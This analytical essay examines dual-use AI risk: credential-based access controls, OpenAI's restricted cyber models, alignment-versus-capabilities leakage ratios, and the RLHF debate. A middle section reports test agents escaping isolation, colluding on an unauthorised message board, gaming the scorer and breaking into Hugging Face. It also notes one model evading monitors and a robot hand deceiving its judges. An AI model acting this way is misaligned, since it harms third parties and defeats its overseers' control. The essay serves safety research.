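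AI companies face this problem with individual requests. "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" is an ordinary question for someone designing a vaccine, but the answer could also help someone alter a virus so that vaccines no longer work against it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to argue that companies are assessing the wrong thing. The wording is the same whoever asks, so reading it more carefully won't show whether an answer would be harmful.

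A company that judges requests only by their wording refuses some scientists who have good reasons to ask and answers some people without good reasons. Answering on wording alone also allows *decomposition attacks*, in which someone breaks a plainly dangerous request into innocent-looking questions and puts the answers together.

The usual safeguards do little about this. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but vaccine designers lose it too. Developers can instead train the model to consider context, or add a separate filter that reads requests and answers. Both can take account of a user's claim to work in a hospital, but anyone can make that claim.

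Wybitul proposes to get the context from outside the conversation. The system would work as follows:

1. The company and outside experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and level of risk. They break large topics into parts, such as how to obtain a pathogen and how to grow it, and judge how often each part serves harmless or harmful purposes.
2. They decide what proof a user needs for each category. In an example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everybody, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
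3. As the model writes an answer, the system checks whether the answer falls into one of these categories.
4. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the right credentials. A user who has them gets the answer. One who does not gets a refusal and a message explaining how to qualify. When the classification is uncertain, the system can instead record the exchange and send the answer for a further check.

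Proof of identity would cost less than $2 per user, and it would mostly deter people and help investigators after an incident. The certificates would do more to keep dangerous people out. A decomposition attack becomes harder because the innocent-looking questions now also require credentials.

The third step is the least developed. Companies could train separate models with different knowledge, so that an unauthorised user's model lacks the restricted knowledge, but a company might need dozens of them. Companies could also use filters like those they already have. These are often less capable than the model they monitor, because a large filter would slow down every answer, and attackers can exploit the difference.

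Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small module inside the model. To answer a question about viruses, the model would have to activate the virology module, which would trigger the check. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody had tried this when the paper appeared, and none of the three methods had been tested on risk categories of this sort.

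The paper's best evidence concerns how much the checks would inconvenience users. Even if a badly designed system demanded credentials for every question about pathogens, it would affect only about 0.85% of requests, while an existing set of filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Wybitul got the 0.85% figure by searching the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words such as "virus" and "microb". But an average over all users is a poor guide to how often biologists would be affected. Most people would never notice the checks, but a student without a certificate, or a researcher in a country that does not issue one, might meet them every day. The proposal allows for manual approval in such cases.

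It also creates a record linking people's identities to their questions, and Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks. Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from what harmless users need, in which case the experts could not restrict it without shutting out many people.

A more basic weakness is that credentials show who someone is but only suggest what they intend. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an access system would have approved him, because he could easily have obtained a biosafety certificate. Criminals can also steal or borrow an account. And the system works only if the model stays on the company's computers, so it cannot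 control who uses a model whose weights are public.

These weaknesses make the title's "will solve" too strong. The proposal would still be an improvement in one case, where a company now refuses everyone. Letting verified users past the refusal would help them without taking anything from the rest. It would add some risk, because a few people would get answers that nobody got before. The size of that risk depends on how hard the credentials are to get.

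### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Cybersecurity companies already apply a version of this idea. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders in Daybreak, its programme for these companies. According to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026), Daybreak Blue supports a broad range of defensive work, while Daybreak Red covers more closely supervised work such as penetration testing. OpenAI named sixteen partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Their customers receive the findings but not access to the models.

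In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for approved users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing it responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as linking several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. The version of Sol available through Daybreak Blue responded to 2%, so approval at that level made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests.

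The partners' safeguards can include identity checks, limits on which systems they may test, and records of what they do. Help Net Security notes that no fixed set applies to every job, and that the partner and its customer agree on the boundaries. This approach is flexible, but the protection may vary from one contract to the next. It also makes use of the written permission that a penetration tester can get from a system's owner, which is much better evidence of a legitimate purpose than a professional qualification and has no equivalent in biology.

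OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as Critical for cybersecurity. After delaying parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, it released the model broadly on 3 September 2026 in a form that refuses advanced cyber requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with Daybreak Blue users to follow.

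OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has further filters and monitoring behind them. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a determined attacker may try methods that they do not include.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Like Wybitul's proposal, this approach considers the person as well as the wording of the request. But Wybitul's system would lift restrictions for biologists who provide credentials, whereas OpenAI adds to the standard restrictions for users it has flagged.

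Some of the burden has fallen on legitimate users. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the company's warning that they might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and could even interrupt work that did not appear to involve cybersecurity. On the day of the release, OpenAI announced $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That may help smaller organisations, which would otherwise find it hard to compete with the named partners for access.

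Later tests suggest that OpenAI had good reason to restrict something. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, this one had no planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra broke through in all 11 of the runs it finished, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

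Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on computer security, responded by telling them to take old systems offline and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

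A mistake in the set-up makes the result somewhat less impressive. The models began with more access to the internal network than the researchers intended, though without login details, so the test did not measure whether they could get in from outside. The simulation also had no security team trying to stop them. More importantly for Astra's release, the researchers had switched off its cyber safeguards. The result is evidence of what a user could do if the safeguards failed, but not of how often they fail.

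### An attack that nobody requested

Access controls can help only if the danger comes from the person using the model. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the models as *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by choosing and taking their own actions.

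OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters from its public products. It kept the agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company.

OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the programs in the test, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" in which agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

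OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Summarising their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

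The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computers that the group could share. The investigators rarely found signs that an agent was trying to deceive people. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

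The attack on another company also did nothing to improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text for their tasks by cheating. They had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way, but OpenAI found that its own version of the scorer didn't check for this.

METR and Redwood accepted no payment from OpenAI for this work, but they depended on the company for data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or whether its own report was accurate. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully show what caused its behaviour. The finding that agents were trying to beat the test is still well supported, because what they did and what they wrote both point to it.

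OpenAI identified several causes in how it had trained and tested the models:

- **Cheating:** during training, some agents had received high rewards for getting around a task instead of doing it, which may have made similar behaviour more likely later.
- **Persistence:** agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.
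- **Communication:** agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to share discoveries and divide up the work.
- **Borrowed goals:** agents took instructions from one another. One hesitated over an action it had described as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

Some agents refused. A few called the attack unethical and left the message board, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data.

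OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

None of these causes involves a person with bad intentions. Someone analyzing ExploitGym as a dual-use technology would ask who might obtain the models and attack somebody with them. The answer would have been reassuring, because the only users were OpenAI's own researchers, who were trying to find out how dangerous the models were. They would have passed any identity check in Wybitul's system. Giving trusted people a model that refuses less is reasonable if the risk comes from untrusted people, but in this case it also removed some of the protection against the model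 itself.

The label does not deserve all the blame for what went wrong. In its reports, OpenAI does not attribute its decisions to dual-use reasoning, and it isolated the agents because it knew they might do something dangerous. The 2023 American definition also covered loss of control. But a researcher could carefully follow the narrower definitions from the life sciences and language research without ever asking what the models might do when used by honest people.

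### Is the capability dangerous either way?

A sceptic could reply that the distinction matters little in practice. The agents could break into Hugging Face only because they were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and a criminal with the same models could have done much more damage on purpose. OpenAI warns that other people may use similar abilities deliberately once they become more widely available. If the ability is the source of both dangers, calling it dual-use already identifies what to worry about.

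The reply is right about how serious the danger is. Hugging Face would have had to repair the same systems whether or not a criminal had directed the agents. Several precautions work against both dangers, such as fixing flaws quickly, isolating important systems and delaying a model until its safeguards are ready. Even some safeguards that OpenAI built for its customers would have helped. In later tests, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

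The reply is much weaker as a guide to choosing precautions. The expected harm from a technology, which earlier sections called h(T), has two parts here:

h(T) = harm from misuse + harm from loss of control

Greater ability tends to increase both the risk of misuse and the risk that an agent exceeds its instructions, but other things can change one without the other. Checking customers' identities reduces misuse but does nothing about an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for a trusted customer. Training an agent to stay within its instructions reduces the risk of another Hugging Face incident, but an agent that reliably follows instructions will also follow a criminal's, unless it has learned to refuse them.

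OpenAI made this distinction when it prepared Astra for release, listing malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to harm. It noted that the second also applied inside the company during development. It then built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it is considerably better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws.

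That result is encouraging, but it came from a simulation OpenAI designed after it knew what had gone wrong, and models may behave differently in situations their developers did not anticipate. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and when testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. A fall in detected attempts would therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour in Astra than in Sol.

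Even so, ranking models by ability alone would be misleading here. Astra would rank as more dangerous than Sol, both when used by a criminal and when acting by itself. With the safeguards off, it probably is more dangerous in a criminal's hands. But according to OpenAI's evidence, it is less likely than Sol to start an attack by itself, though an attack it did start could be worse. A company deciding whether to let its staff use Astra needs to know this, and would not find out by asking who might misuse the model.

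## How can a gain for alignment be weighed against faster AI progress?

Identity checks and monitoring apply to a model that already exists. An alignment researcher has to decide earlier, before starting a project that would help make AI safe but would also help other people build more powerful AI. Weighing the benefit against the harm requires a common measure. Most proposals use time, so the question becomes whether the project makes alignment more likely to be ready before dangerous AI is.

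### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general approach, called differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom thought a technology with large commercial potential probably couldn't be prevented, because too many independent powers could develop it. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. People have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes over their order.

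Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He regarded an advance as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it. A dual-use technology can therefore be worth speeding up, slowing down, or neither.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, model their approach on clean energy, where governments reduced the harm from fossil fuels partly by bringing forward technologies that could replace them. The approach works elsewhere only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. In the first version of the paper, they called the approach a "principle" of responsible innovation. In the revised title they call it a "consideration", and in the abstract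 they describe it as one way to generate options that then need a fuller assessment.

Foresight is the harder condition to meet. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, describes a failure of foresight in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with nuclear weapons, or when the technology improves gradually. It is harder for general-purpose technologies and for effects that arise through several steps.

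Sandberg nevertheless considers AI a very clear case, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a way to make it safe. This is a good argument about the order in which two finished technologies should arrive, but it helps less with a research project that contributes to both, because such a project usually affects capabilities through several steps.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that the category is defined well enough to be useful. A missile shield protects cities, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that one person could use to alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often find such cases obvious yet give opposite answers.

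Bostrom's 2002 list of the technologies most worth promoting included superintelligence, because it could help protect the world against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and wonders whether such judgements mostly follow the fears of the time. Funders already use such classifications to choose projects, so a wrong one could do real damage. Nielsen recommends repeated evaluation by people from different backgrounds, but does not claim to have a better category.

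### The friendliness and leakage ratios

Gooen and Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, tried to make the comparison exact. FAI is "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. They assume that aligned AI requires a fixed amount of further alignment research, F, and AGI a fixed amount of further capabilities research, G. In their model, the resulting AI is friendly if researchers complete F before G, and unfriendly if they complete G first.

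The *friendliness ratio* compares the two amounts:

f = F / G

The *leakage ratio* of a project is the capabilities research it produces for each unit of alignment research:

l = capability units produced / alignment units produced

A project does net good, on this model, when

l < 1 / f, which is the same as l < G / F.

In one example, alignment needs 2,000 more units of research and general AI needs 200, so f, the ratio of the two, is 10. A project may therefore leak at most 0.1 units of capabilities research for each unit of alignment research it produces. A mathematics paper with a leakage ratio of 0.09 meets this limit, but a rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 does not, even though it produces about six times as much alignment research as capabilities research.

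A second model adds speed. Suppose an organisation sets out to make sure that alignment finishes first. Each year it produces Fᵢ units of alignment research and leaks Gᵢ units of capabilities research, while the rest of the world produces Fₑ and Gₑ. Alignment finishes first when

F / (Fᵢ + Fₑ) < G / (Gᵢ + Gₑ)

which rearranges to

Fᵢ > f × Gₑ − Fₑ + f × Gᵢ.

Since Gᵢ equals l × Fᵢ, the organisation needs

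Fᵢ > (f × Gₑ − Fₑ) / (1 − f × l)

as long as f × l is below 1. With f at 10 and almost no alignment research elsewhere, an organisation that leaked nothing would have to produce ten times as much as all the world's capabilities research. At a leakage ratio of 0.05 it would need twenty times as much, and at 0.09 a hundred times. At 0.1 no amount would be enough. Gooen and Shovelain call these numbers "a bit depressing", but they chose them to illustrate the equations and did not estimate the real ones.

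### A worked example

The following numbers are also invented. Suppose alignment needs 100 more units of research and the world produces 5 a year, so it will be ready in 20 years. Dangerous AI needs 300 more units of capabilities research and the world produces 20 a year, so it will arrive in 15 years. At these rates, alignment will be ready 5 years after dangerous AI arrives.

Now suppose a group can add one of the three projects in the table to this work. Each would contribute 10 units to alignment. Project A would also contribute 30 units to capabilities, Project B 50, and Project C 35.

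| | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment late by | Alignment speed needed to finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 20 years | 15 years | 5 years | 6.67 units a year |
| Project A (10 and 30) | 18 years | 13.5 years | 4.5 years | 6.67 units a year |
| Project B (10 and 50) | 18 years | 12.5 years | 5.5 years | 7.2 units a year |
| Project C (10 and 35) | 18 years | 13.25 years | 4.75 years | 6.79 units a year |

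All three projects are dual-use and bring dangerous AI closer, but A shortens the delay by half a year and B lengthens it by half a year.

The break-even point follows from the two speeds. A project that adds x alignment units saves x/5 years of alignment work, and if it also adds y capability units it brings dangerous AI forward by y/20 years. The delay shrinks when

x / 5 > y / 20, or y / x < 4.

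A project can therefore leak up to 4 capability units for each alignment unit before it makes the delay worse.

Gooen and Shovelain's rule gives a stricter limit for the same numbers, because G / F is 300/100, or 3. Project C falls between the two limits. With C, alignment would be less late, but there would also be less time to catch up, so the remaining alignment work would have to go slightly faster than before to finish first. C's value depends on how people expect to close the rest of the gap. C shortens the delay needed if governments can hold back dangerous AI for a few years, but it makes the task a little harder if the only remedy is more alignment research.

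The stricter limit is also the right one for a whole research programme. Ten projects like C would finish the alignment work, but they would add 350 capability units when only 300 remain before AI becomes dangerous. Dangerous AI would still arrive before the alignment work was finished, even though each project would reduce the delay.

### Why yes or no is not enough

The opposite verdicts on A and B illustrate the argument of *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short post about whether people worried about AI should do alignment research inside AI companies. According to the post, most practical alignment techniques both bring powerful AI closer and improve the chance of surviving it, and nobody should reduce that to a yes or a no. People had argued over whether RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, was an alignment technique or a capabilities technique. The post calls it both, with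 a poor ratio of alignment gain to AI progress.

The post describes RLHF's "acceleration-to-alignment ratio" as not high enough, but its argument requires the ratio to be too high, since more acceleration for each unit of alignment is worse. Its substantive complaint is that RLHF helps a great deal with making products that customers can use but much less with preventing a superintelligent AI from killing everyone, and the ratio depends on which kind of help counts as alignment. For example, a method might add 30 units of capability and 10 units of help with making products usable, only 2 of which also help prevent catastrophe. Its ratio is 3 if all 10 units count as alignment and 15 if only those 2 do, so two researchers could agree about everything the method does and still disagree about whether its ratio is low enough.

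The post also gives a reason to distrust a researcher's own estimate. According to the post, people who join an AI company will probably look for work with a good ratio, fail to find it, and settle for work just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. People with many ideas should do better than people devoted to a single big idea, because they can easily drop one. If that is right, an estimate only slightly better than break-even is weak evidence when it comes from someone who already wants to do the project.

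### Uncertainty and the order of discovery

One commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post objected that research, unlike a video game, does not produce points. Progress depends on particular insights, some of which alignment and capabilities may share, and nobody knows how to measure F or G. Another commenter compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy from factors that were mostly unknown when it appeared. The comparison is fair, because such an equation can help people identify what they need to find out, but they can't yet use it to decide whether to publish a paper.

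If the model's forecast is exactly right, Projects A and B are equally useless, because alignment arrives too late in either case. They differ in value only if the forecast might be wrong. Suppose the best guess for the delay is 5 years, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. Alignment then has about a 31% chance of coming first. Project A raises this to about 33%, and Project B lowers it to about 29%. If everyone knew the delay to within a few months, neither project would make a noticeable difference.

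These figures still assume that the outcome depends entirely on whether alignment or general AI is finished first. A reply in the same discussion called this the paper's most controversial assumption, "and hopefully false". If people have a long time to study and correct general AI as it develops, finishing alignment a little late may not be fatal.

A ratio also treats early and late research as interchangeable. A commenter called jessicat expected alignment research to change over time. Early work would be mathematical, aiming to show how a sufficiently capable AI could be made safe if one existed, and would do little to speed up AI progress. Later work would need abilities that would also be enough to build a dangerous system, so it would speed up progress a great deal. A single average would be too pessimistic about the early work and too optimistic about the later work.

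In the tech-tree game in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, each technology matters for what it unlocks, so the game deals directly with the order in which technologies are developed. Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to a good superintelligent AI that does not pass too close to a bad one. A weak player cannot choose the path, so Steiner's advice is to work out where the dominant approach to AI is heading and do research that would favour the good outcomes there.

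Under the first strategy, a research group might avoid the most commercially successful methods. Under the second, it would study them closely, even at a worse leakage ratio, because the results are more likely to apply to the systems that companies build. Steiner says that nobody has the real tree, so researchers have to rely on rules based on what they can see nearby, such as a leakage ratio.

### Publication and adoption

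Gooen and Shovelain count only the capabilities research that reaches the group that eventually builds general AI, so safety organisations could share risky results among themselves without adding to the count. If Project B could keep half of its 50 capability units private and still publish all 10 of its alignment units, its ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5 and it would become worth doing. But withholding a paper usually withholds its alignment work too. If Project B published only 5 alignment units and 25 capability units, its ratio would still be 5.

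jessicat thought secrecy would eventually be essential, because researchers would need dangerous capabilities in order to build a safe AI. The reply was that such secrets would be among the most dangerous in history, and would probably last no more than 20 years. Steiner is sceptical of secrecy for a different reason. Publishing brings money and prestige, which pay for more research, whereas hoarded secrets quickly lose their value. He thinks that researchers should mostly avoid work that would be bad for others to know about, and reserve secrecy for special cases, such as a project that turns out to be more dangerous than it first looked. He expects more disagreement about this than about the rest of his advice.

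Secrecy also gets harder as more groups make the same discovery. Sandberg describes the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can act for all of them. If each of n groups has a probability p of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

when they decide independently. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of error each, that comes to 64%. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps when a project is purely protective, because it can go ahead even if most funders mistakenly reject it. A dual-use project gets both effects. It will probably find a sponsor, whether or not it deserves one.

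The effect of a public result depends on who uses it. In the model, a project counts as alignment progress as soon as someone makes the discovery, but the discovery protects nobody unless the developers of dangerous AI adopt it. Nielsen similarly argues that an aligned system built by one group does not make its enemies' systems aligned. Ten units of alignment that only careful developers use could be worth much less than ten units built into a tool everyone wants. This favours commercially useful methods such as RLHF, which usually also speed up AI progress the most.

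Commercial use can also change the speed of other people's work, which Gooen and Shovelain assume is constant. Suppose companies earn money from Project A's results and spend some of it on research, so that capabilities progress rises from 20 units a year to 21. Dangerous AI then arrives in about 12.9 years instead of 13.5, and alignment is 5.1 years late. This 5% rise is enough to make Project A harmful, although the project's own ratio has not changed.

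### Lost in the crowd

Even if an alignment project speeds up AI progress only slightly, that effect has to be compared with the project's benefit to alignment. A researcher might dismiss the speedup because hundreds of thousands of people already work on AI and one project can't noticeably accelerate them. But one researcher's contribution to alignment is also tiny, so the same reasoning would make alignment research pointless.

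Steiner gives rough figures of 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. If everyone within each group contributes equally, a year of one person's alignment work brings alignment forward by 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day. A year of an average AI worker's time brings dangerous AI forward by 1/300,000 of a year, or less than two minutes. The crowd argument is very strong on these assumptions, because an alignment researcher's side effects would have to speed up dangerous AI a thousand times as much as an average AI worker does to cancel the benefit.

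Steiner answers that alignment researchers are not spread evenly over the field, again using robustness to unusual inputs as his example. He counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, so one good paper would be a fiftieth of the subfield. That overstates the share, because researchers also publish robustness work elsewhere. But many of the papers offered tricks for protecting current products. Someone who expects superintelligent AI will look for the kind of robustness that such a system would need, and that kind is also more useful for building one. Steiner guesses that this makes the paper effectively one of about ten.

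A crowd of ten does not settle the matter, because it leaves out how much this kind of robustness contributes to dangerous AI. Call its share of capabilities progress s. One researcher in ten then brings dangerous AI forward by s/10 of a year for each year of work, and the side effect cancels the benefit when

s / 10 = 1 / 300, or s = 1/30.

If this kind of robustness accounts for 1% of the progress towards dangerous AI, the researcher makes dangerous AI arrive about nine hours sooner and alignment about 29 hours sooner. If it accounts for 10%, dangerous AI arrives more than three and a half days sooner, and the work does net harm.

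Both the ten and the 300 are loose guesses from 2023. If more people have since come to take superintelligent AI seriously, each person's side effects are smaller. But more alignment researchers would also reduce each person's share of the benefit, so the break-even point could move either way. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have found what a researcher finds. If a company would have discovered the same method six months later, the project brought the method's side effects forward by only six months. The same discount applies to any part of the alignment benefit that others would have produced.

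RLHF is Steiner's main evidence that alignment work can noticeably affect AI progress even amid all the other research, because alignment researchers put effort into it before profit-seeking companies did. One prominent success is weak evidence about the typical project, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that side effects are always negligible. Large side effects are most likely to come from researchers whose methods work well enough that everyone else wants to use them.

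## Does alignment research also make AI more dangerous?

RLHF, which trains models using human ratings, is the clearest example of a safety technique that people outside safety research also wanted. Its critics say it brought powerful AI closer by making chatbots profitable. A newer complaint is that people with bad aims can also use alignment techniques. For example, they can make a model refuse to discuss a massacre with the same method that makes it refuse to explain bomb-making.

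Alignment research can lead to harm in two separate ways. It can speed up capabilities, which may be dangerous even if everyone who uses the research means well. It can also succeed in making a model do what its controller wants, when the controller wants something harmful.

### How RLHF made language models useful

A language model begins as a *base model*, which developers train to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but isn't trained to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with five more, because the web is full of lists of questions. Developers usually begin to correct this by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written.

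RLHF comes next. The model that learns to predict people's preferences, called the *reward model*, gives each answer a score, r. For two answers, A and B, the usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that is one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one that is three points ahead has a 95% chance. Finally, developers train the language model itself to increase

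r − β × (distance from the model before this step)

where the distance measures how far the model's choice of words has moved, and β sets how much that counts. Without this penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that score well with the reward model but that no person would choose.

Choosing between two answers is easier than writing an excellent one, and a reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A company could therefore get a more useful product without paying to train a larger model. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

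### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. He had never expected RLHF to solve alignment, because people often can't judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to test more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. These methods also learn from expensive human judgements, an approach that most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical. He thought it would be hard to make progress on the difficult problems until somebody had made the basic method work.

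Working systems also let researchers study real failures. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites this example to argue that RLHF rewards whatever wins approval, including deception.

Critics worry that RLHF hides problems and makes unsafe models look safe. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. He also doubts that companies would have looked for deeper solutions without RLHF, since they had plenty of other quick fixes to try.

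He answered the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that other people would have developed it anyway as it came to matter more. He also thought that slowing progress would cause problems later, since companies that underestimated AI for longer would then increase their spending more suddenly. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

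### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought the improved underlying model and the free, simple chat interface mattered more than RLHF. He thought people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out soon anyway.

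The disagreement narrowed once they put numbers on it. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the extra money would go more directly towards powerful AI and more companies had joined the race. Both estimates are guesses, and both cover ChatGPT's whole effect, only part of which was due to RLHF.

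Comparing two OpenAI models is one possible way to test how large that part was. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people rated most highly, and trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model. Christiano described the improvement as real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data or used other methods, so the difference between the models may not come from the reward model alone. The older model had also already benefited from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of human feedback.

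The critic found better support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its behavior would suggest that imitation training was a poor substitute. But an outsider had only guessed that Microsoft skipped RLHF, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly.

Another objection was that Christiano's defence undermined itself, because his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most research mainly makes things happen sooner, and that judging whether the work was bad on balance requires weighing its harms against its benefits. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it makes his defence depend on the early start having helped alignment.

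He conceded that it had helped less than he hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they required models about 100 times larger than he expected. Researchers could have spent the intervening years on something else and waited for companies to develop RLHF. By Steiner's rough count, there were 300 alignment researchers. If RLHF brought dangerous AI one week closer, the early start had to save them about six person-years of work to compensate, or about 92 if it brought dangerous AI 16 weeks closer.

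### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Researchers in its *mechanistic* branch try to work out, step by step, how a model produces its answers. This work could help safety researchers find a model that behaves well while planning something else. It could also help engineers build a better model, since a machine is usually easier to improve when you understand it.

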